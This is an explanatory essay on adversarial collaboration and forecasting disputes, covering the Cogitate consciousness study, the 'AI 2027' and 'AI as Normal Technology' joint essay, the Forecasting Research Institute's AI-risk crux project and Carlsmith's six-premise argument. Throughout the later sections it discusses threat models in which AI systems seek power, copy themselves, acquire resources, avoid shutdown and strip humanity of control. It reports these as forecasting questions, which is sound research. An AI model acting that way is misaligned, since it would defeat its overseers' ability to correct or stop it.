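Each theory failed on an important prediction. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the two bursts of activity that workspace theory predicted, although the same analysis found that pattern elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theory passed the duration test, but by a generous standard, since only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the image was shown. The recordings did not show the lasting synchrony that the theory required.

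Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that adversaries don't change their minds, and that when they meet an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points". At the announcement, Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, suggested that the missing synchrony might be due to "sampling limitations". This is plausible, since only 12 electrodes covered the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suspected that the second burst was missing because the participants' minds had wandered. In a written reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, defenders of the workspace theory stress the predictions they consider validated, including the first burst.

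Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) responded later in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes a follow-up study in monkeys and mice. They write that a burst when the image vanishes "is not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, because it should occur only if the participant notices the change. The theory's prediction for the time between the bursts has also changed. For the human study, it predicted that the brain would store the image silently, but in the new protocol it predicts that the brain actively maintains the image for as long as the person or animal is conscious of it.

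Scientists are entitled to revise a theory, and the new version may be better. But anyone can compare the two protocols and see that the prediction was weakened after it failed. Without a published prediction, the revision would look like the theory's original claim.

### When the agreed test misses the point

Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that 124 people signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and complaining that the Cogitate study had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the study for *Nature* and has a rival theory. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who also signed the letter, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

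Ferrante and colleagues largely accept the premise. They say that nobody can easily test the mathematical core of either theory, so they tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness. A theorist can therefore give up the claim about location and keep the core. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, warn that this is a general hazard, because when every theory needs a prediction about the same experiment, the organisers may end up with an experiment that is peripheral to all of them.

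Robinson and colleagues' own collaboration, which compares three theories, deals with this by recording each camp's confidence in each prediction. An observer can then use these figures to apply Bayes' rule to the results.

Before spending any money, an organiser can calculate how far an experiment would shift the odds between two rival theories. Suppose one camp gives a result a 90% chance and its rival gives it 60%. If the result occurs, the odds on the first camp's theory rise by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of four (0.1 / 0.4). If both camps say 60%, the experiment can't distinguish between their theories, however well they run it.

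### What participants say afterwards

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects and received replies from 29 people in 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". One participant said that the people involved just open their minds a little wider.

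No respondent said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Perhaps the results were balanced. One arbiter thought that both sides had exaggerated beforehand, which would explain why nobody conceded. But people whose theories did badly may also have ignored the survey or described unfavourable results as balanced.

The sample is a bigger problem, because every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. So it isn't surprising that 27 of the 29 respondents would take part in another adversarial collaboration, nine of them with reservations. If none of the 58 people who didn't reply had seen any change in beliefs, the share reporting a shift would fall from 34% to 11%. Isch and colleagues also relied on respondents' memories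 and didn't measure their beliefs before and after the collaborations. Tetlock and Clark had taken part in one of the projects on the list and had promoted the method in print.

The arbiters noticed that working with an opponent helped whether or not anyone changed their mind, because it forced both teams to justify choices they would otherwise have made without comment. They could see which choices each team would have made alone, and thought these would have led the teams to confident and contradictory results.

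### Language models as assistants

Agreeing on what to test takes much of the effort in an adversarial collaboration, and researchers have begun to use language models for part of it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did this in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), which addresses a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate the share even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

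Language models extracted each camp's claims from the published debate, organised them, and suggested experiments. The researchers used this output to identify the central disagreements, then refined the suggested designs into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People did overestimate more when the two ethnicities matched. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

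That is a better outcome than most of Isch's respondents described, but it is not evidence that the AI caused it. The team did not compare their collaboration with one that had no AI, and this dispute was narrow enough for two experiments to address directly. The team also suggests that participants may see a model as an impartial observer, though in a dispute about AI risk that would depend on whose model it was.

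### Forms of adversarial summary

Many disputes have no decisive experiment, or none that anyone can run yet. The opponents can still write an *adversarial summary*, which states each side's case in terms that side accepts and lists where they agree and disagree. Unlike adversarial collaboration, it has no standard protocol, and its several forms give outsiders different kinds of records of the dispute.

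The oldest method is a rule for conversation that Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, proposed in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. Each side should state the other's position to the other's satisfaction before arguing against it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later popularised a version as "Rapoport's rules". Suppose a sceptic says, "You think AI will come to hate us," and a concerned expert rejects this summary. The sceptic tries again with "You think a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop us switching it off." The expert accepts that, and the sceptic can now say which step looks wrong. However, a stubborn opponent could withhold approval until the summary promotes their position instead of just describing it. The rule also produces no record unless somebody writes the summaries down.

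In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a scored test called the *ideological Turing test*. People answer questions as if they held the opposing view, and judges who hold that view try to pick out the impostors. If the judges do no better than guessing, the impostors pass. The test shows whether the sceptics and the concerned experts can each describe the other's view convincingly. But people may pass by picking up the right vocabulary, and someone who passes may still not know what would change an opponent's mind.

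A jointly signed list of agreements and disagreements, like the joint statements by expert witnesses in English courts, is the most useful output for an outsider, who can read it years later and hold the signatories to it. However, signatories can mean different things by the same vague sentence.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known AI example is a list of this kind. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month.

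At first the two camps argued in separate publications. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticized six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground was hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

That November they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had talked to both camps, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay lists 11 points of agreement. A key term is "strong AGI", which means AI systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

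| Subject | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, but if it came within a decade, the world would not be normal | Whether it is likely within a decade, and whether developers could build it without a long period of feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI could outscore the best people on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about AI's ability to do real jobs |
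| Everyday reliability | AI may still sometimes fail badly in 2029 at tasks such as booking a flight | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years |
| Making AI share human aims | Nobody has solved this, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
| AI that does AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to an explosion of ability or run into bottlenecks |

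They also agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments need more technical expertise.

The joint essay locates the dispute more precisely than the earlier rebuttal did. The AI Futures Project had attacked six theses, including the claim that controlling AI is enough even if nobody can make it share human aims. In the joint essay, the "AI 2027" authors accept that other safeguards help with weaker systems, and expect them to fail only as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. So the camps disagree about whether safeguards would work on systems that don't exist yet, but could recommend the same safeguards for today's systems.

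### What the joint essay leaves out

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date, although they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Neither camp gave a probability of catastrophe. Several of the agreements use words as vague as the IPCC's "unlikely". Both camps think it "possible" that AI will outscore people on most tests by 2028, but one person could agree to that while putting the probability at 20% and another while putting it at 90%. The phrase "at least as big a deal as the internet" could describe either a useful new industry or the end of human control.

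They also did not find a forecast to bet on, though they say they are working on measurements that would show early which of their two predicted futures is happening. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find none. Karger's team also had trouble finding such disagreements among participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Events over the next few years may therefore do little to show which camp is right, because both camps expect much the same ones.

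### Success without a change of mind

Everyone who signed the essay kept their main thesis, but the essay is still useful to people who have to make decisions while the dispute continues. Both camps support independent audits, so a minister can require them without deciding who is right about 2035. The minister also learns to investigate whether strong AGI is likely within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework would fail if it arrived that soon, so someone who thinks that likely can't cite them as a reason to relax, while someone who thinks it very unlikely has less reason to plan for the "AI 2027" scenario.

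The essay also corrects caricatures of both camps. All three of the "AI 2027" authors' median dates for superintelligence are later than 2027, though the title might suggest they are sure of that year. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could eventually automate most of today's cognitive tasks, which a reader who knew only their title might not guess, since it can suggest that AI will change little.

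Kahneman made a similar defence of adversarial collaborations. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), he argued that they can be valuable even if the adversaries never change their minds, because other people might. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that this is the best anyone can hope for. The hope is reasonable, but Isch and colleagues surveyed only participants. To find out whether readers change their minds, researchers would have to survey them before and after they read a joint paper.

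An early commenter on the joint essay asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each camp's view. The closest answer is in a footnote, where Kapoor and Narayanan say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning that the systems build better versions of themselves. They don't say how much improvement would count or how much it would change their view.

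## What evidence would change each side's mind about AI catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute had put that commenter's question to 22 people in the spring of 2023. It asked them to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view of a disputed claim. The claim here was that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the project, and their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

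### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

All eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to give a figure above 10%. The organisers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

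The project defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

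| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The arguments explain little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to outside events: OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

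Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might have failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or reasoned differently about the world in general.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, participants wrote down the best three arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both listed, for example, the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for catastrophe is mostly theoretical. This evidence is good but not conclusive. The organisers compared the lists themselves, whereas Rapoport's rule requires each side to approve the other's summary of its arguments. Some participants also complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

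### What a crux is worth

For each possible crux, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. If C is the event and U is the catastrophe:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

*Value of information* (VOI) is how much learning the answer would change one person's belief, in expectation. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance and the crux event a 20% chance. They would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, so the two possible moves are 18.8 points down and 4.7 points up:

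expected shift = 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It measures the distance from an old belief p to a new belief q as:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues then compare each crux with the most informative question possible, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. The example crux scores about 5% of that maximum, which they offer as roughly equivalent to the median concerned participant's best crux. It looks somewhat stronger when measured in percentage points. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move this person's forecast by 37.5 points on average, and the crux would move it by a fifth as much.

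The two moves in the example cancel out, since 0.2 × 18.8 equals 0.8 × 4.7. This must be true for any coherent forecaster, because one who expected future evidence to make them more worried on average should already be more worried.

A sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A search for cruxes therefore can't find a question that a sceptic expects to convince them. It can only find an unlikely event that would raise their estimate a lot, or a more likely one that would raise it a little.

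### The two sides' cruxes have little in common

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. This table gives median answers for some of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
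|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates have halved | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Evaluators find that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
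| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

Solving alignment, which means making AI systems share human aims, would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of harmful behaviour and about whether technology capable of killing everyone was coming. Research that addresses one side's doubts may therefore not address the other's.

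Six of the questions had no value for the median participant on either side. They included whether American growth would speed up, whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a party-political issue. Neither group thought that faster American growth would show how dangerous AI is, though people often argue about AI's effect on the economy as if it did.

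### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much learning an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people, in expectation:

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

Here w is the pair's pooled probability of the event, which Rosenberg and colleagues calculate from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. If VOD is positive, the question is a *convergent crux*. If it is negative, the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer, and the question is a *divergent crux*.

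The most prominent convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can acquire resources, avoid deactivation "in the wild", and work out how to copy themselves without human help. This was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
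|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The pooled chance of the finding is 22.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 1.2 points or 5% smaller than the current one. This slightly overstates the reduction. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7, a reduction of 1.0 point. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have taken the 5%, which is correct on their logarithmic scale, and applied it to the gap in percentage points.

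Neither result brings Yael and Blake to a middle position. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake's view barely changes, and the gap between them grows. If evaluators find nothing, which is likelier, Yael becomes a little less worried and the gap shrinks.

Strong convergent cruxes are so rare because a coherent forecaster's average future estimate equals their present one. If Blake and Yael both gave the finding a 22% chance, the expected gap between their estimates, in percentage points, could not shrink. Almost all of the 1.0-point reduction comes from Yael giving the finding a higher probability than the pooled figure.

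A strong convergent crux therefore needs an event that one side expects and the other doesn't, and that both would treat as nearly decisive. In an example invented by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would end nearly all of their disagreement. But real sceptics and concerned experts tend to have similar expectations for the near future, as the XPT and the "AI 2027" discussions also showed.

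Even when the two sides differ on how likely an event is, they may also disagree about what it would mean. The project also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned participants' median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as evidence that people can control very powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Overall, the question was one of the strongest divergent cruxes.

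### Similar fears on different timescales

No single question about the years to 2030 accounted for more than 5 to 10% of the disagreement. The two groups gave much closer forecasts when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The next table gives median probabilities that AI will cause extinction, halve the world's population, or make people so unhappy that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

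| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up to the totals because a different person can be the median each time.)

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon this would give AI power over the world. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, some important tasks to keep needing people, and businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly.

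The label "sceptic" is therefore slightly misleading, and one sceptic said that even a 1% risk was high. But the two groups agree over a thousand years partly because the question counts widespread unhappiness along with extinction. On whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, their medians were still 1% and 32%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. The first row of the table is more useful than the last to a minister deciding what to fund this decade.

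The groups also had different starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". If each of five things has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% when all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, and about 97% when all five must go right for humanity to survive. Evidence about any one of the five won't settle which calculation to start from.

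### Searching for better questions with conditional trees

The 2023 participants found their cruxes mainly through discussion. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic method. A *conditional tree* is a diagram in which each node is a possible event, and the branches show how that event would change the probability of a final outcome. In this study, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

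An interviewer asks an expert for their current estimate of the outcome, and then for an event by 2030 that is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. The interviewer then asks the expert to suppose this event has happened and to name another by 2050, and then a third by 2070. Experts who expect fast progress can choose earlier dates. Afterwards, a team rewrites each event as a forecasting question with exact criteria.

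Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters from the 2023 project spent about a minute on each question and then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising. They also judged ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is a weak test, since nobody had chosen the popular questions for how informative they were about extinction.

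Eleven concerned experts each judged some of the questions too. The figures below are average shares of the maximum VOI.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
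| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high but the signs for safety are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

As in the 2023 project, the superforecasters found questions about visible harm most informative, while the experts also valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded. The two questions the experts found most informative do not resolve until 2070, long after governments must make most of the decisions the answers could inform.

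The ranking of individual questions is fragile. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would raise their probability of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual interview questions was statistically significant.

Conditional trees help with one weakness of the 2023 project, which asked about one crux at a time. Cruxes are probably linked, since AI systems that seek power are also more likely to kill people. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of four alarming events: the first three in the table, and experts concluding that someone could soon make, at fairly low cost, a pathogen capable of causing extinction. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would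 fall to about 0.3% if none of the four events happened and rise to about 10% if all four did. The concerned experts' average was already 16.8%, so even all four events would not bring these sceptics up to the level at which the experts started.

### Which of the 2030 cruxes have resolved?

At least one question from the 2023 project has effectively resolved. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both of those lists, and an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. (Formally, a panel has to agree that AI supplied the key pieces.)

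One of the most famous problems in mathematics was solved years before the deadline. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. Yet by the participants' own forecasts, it should hardly change their views on catastrophe and should do almost nothing to settle their dispute. The median sceptic had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if the problem was solved in time and 0.10% if it wasn't, and the median concerned participant had put it at 20% and 24%.

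The participants may have been wrong about what would change their minds. The concerned participants often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much, but three of them then lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. The Institute could test this directly by asking the 22 participants for new estimates now and comparing them with the ones they predicted.

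The crux about dangerous capabilities appears to be still open, with four years left. If evaluators announce a positive result, the two sides could easily argue about whether it counts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because a leading model needs specialised hardware and people would need a team of engineers to do the same job. One sceptic had the opposite complaint, that a model might pass in a very weak form that threatened nobody.

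The question about five alignment researchers is also open. Christiano is one of the five, and his warnings in November 2026 make it seem unlikely that he has halved his estimate. The answer could still be yes if three of the other four halve theirs.

Other definitions in the project caused similar problems. Another reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, broadly agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. This person's answer to the project's headline question would greatly understate their worry. The same reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests. A participant who says yes could give a much earlier date than one who imagines the same future but says no, so the gap between 2045 and 2450 may partly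 reflect different readings of the question.

### Small groups and unstable forecasts

The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap does not measure how divided AI experts are in general. Each median also depends on only eleven people, and members of the same group often disagreed about what an event would mean. For example, some concerned participants would have been reassured if evaluators discovered dangerous abilities, because the discovery would show that testing works.

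Conditional forecasts can also change a lot with more thought. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened fell from 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question to 17% when they spent an hour, so the event went from raising their concern to lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues also discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, that broke the rules of probability.

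The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the analysis code and each participant's conditional forecasts, listed under an alias. Anyone can use these to recalculate the value of a crux or check how much a result depends on one person.

### Do people follow the evidence or their peers?

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group from alignment researchers becoming less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers' views. The question about those researchers was therefore the strongest divergent crux, because if they stay worried, the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the sceptics wouldn't change their minds.

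Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that important new evidence has appeared, which is a sensible way to use other people's judgment. But people may also adopt the views of friends and colleagues to fit in, and that would produce the same forecasts. The concerned participants came through the effective altruism community and recommendations from a foundation that takes AI risk seriously, so many of them probably share a social circle. Most of the sceptics belong to the much-praised group of superforecasters, and may have their own reasons not to disagree with the group.

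A superforecaster who would change their mind if their peers did hasn't identified what evidence would persuade the first of them to move. If every superforecaster waits for the others, none will move. Organisers could learn more by asking participants how far they would move if their peers were persuaded by arguments the participants had already read and rejected. Someone who would still move a long way is probably following the group.

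## Can an argument for AI risk be written so that others can check each step?

One way to find out which part of the case for AI catastrophe someone rejects is to write the case as a list of premises and ask how probable each one is. Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines one route to existential catastrophe: people build capable AI systems that seek power for themselves, then lose control of them. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

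The argument is about what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make plans to pursue objectives, and understand fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people.

| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
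|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
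| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total comes from the standard rule for a chain of events:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2) × … × P(6 if 1 to 5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Unlike Ines and Tomas, Carlsmith doesn't need the premises to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier premises as true.

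Carlsmith also gives reasons for each number, so a critic can dispute one step without disputing the others. Premise 2 gets 80% because collections of specialised systems that don't plan might do most of the work. Premise 5 gets only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the loss of all human power. Readers can also substitute their own figures. Someone who is now sure of premise 1 would get 7.9% (0.0514 / 0.65), provided the other five numbers still hold.

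The overall probability is much less reliable than the argument's structure. Carlsmith's low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises, so an outsider can't tell which step Carlsmith had come to think more likely.

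### Where the reviewers parted ways

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews and published 12 of them. Nine reviewers gave a probability for all six premises. Two others skipped one premise, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used a shorter version of the argument with three premises. The overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares.

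Among the nine who answered everything, the widest spreads were on premise 3 (0.1% to 80%), premise 5 (0.5% to 95%) and premise 4 (10% to 90%). They were closest on premise 6, which nobody put below 50%. Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because of his answers of 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, the total would have been 0.7%.

Using this format, reviewer Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", arrived at 30%, and another reviewer, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, arrived at about 2%.

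| Premise | Lifland | Engineer | Lifland's answer divided by the engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 75% | 80% | 0.9 |
| 4. Great damage | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Product | 30% | 2.3% | 13 |

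The engineer is slightly more pessimistic than Lifland about whether dangerous AI is coming and whether it would be hard to control. Nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from premise 4, which readers couldn't tell from the totals alone. If the engineer accepted Lifland's 90% for that premise, the engineer's total would rise to 20%. The engineer expects "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the danger, to lead to corrections before anything very bad happens.

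People can use evidence to argue about whether societies would respond to a warning shot from AI. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, points to the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning shot and bets that governments still won't stop the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but answered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that societies did react to. Soares also expects few warning shots, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone.

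Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The product of the first three is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but the product of the last three is 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The superforecasters therefore thought it quite likely that people will be able and tempted to build unsafe systems, but very unlikely that this would end in the loss of human power.

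Carlsmith considers premise 6 largely a question of ethics and was not inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. But differences in values explain little of this gap, because replacing the superforecasters' median of 40% for that premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, so the pooled premises and pooled conclusion again don't match. The exercise changed Carlsmith's view only somewhat, because he did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive.

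### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Soares's main complaint about the method is that it produces low numbers almost automatically. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they say about 50% at every step, the total depends only on the number of steps:

total = (1/2)ⁿ

If someone assigns a 50% probability to each step of an argument, the conclusion gets 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the habit of splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a middling probability, which critics call the *multi-stage fallacy*.

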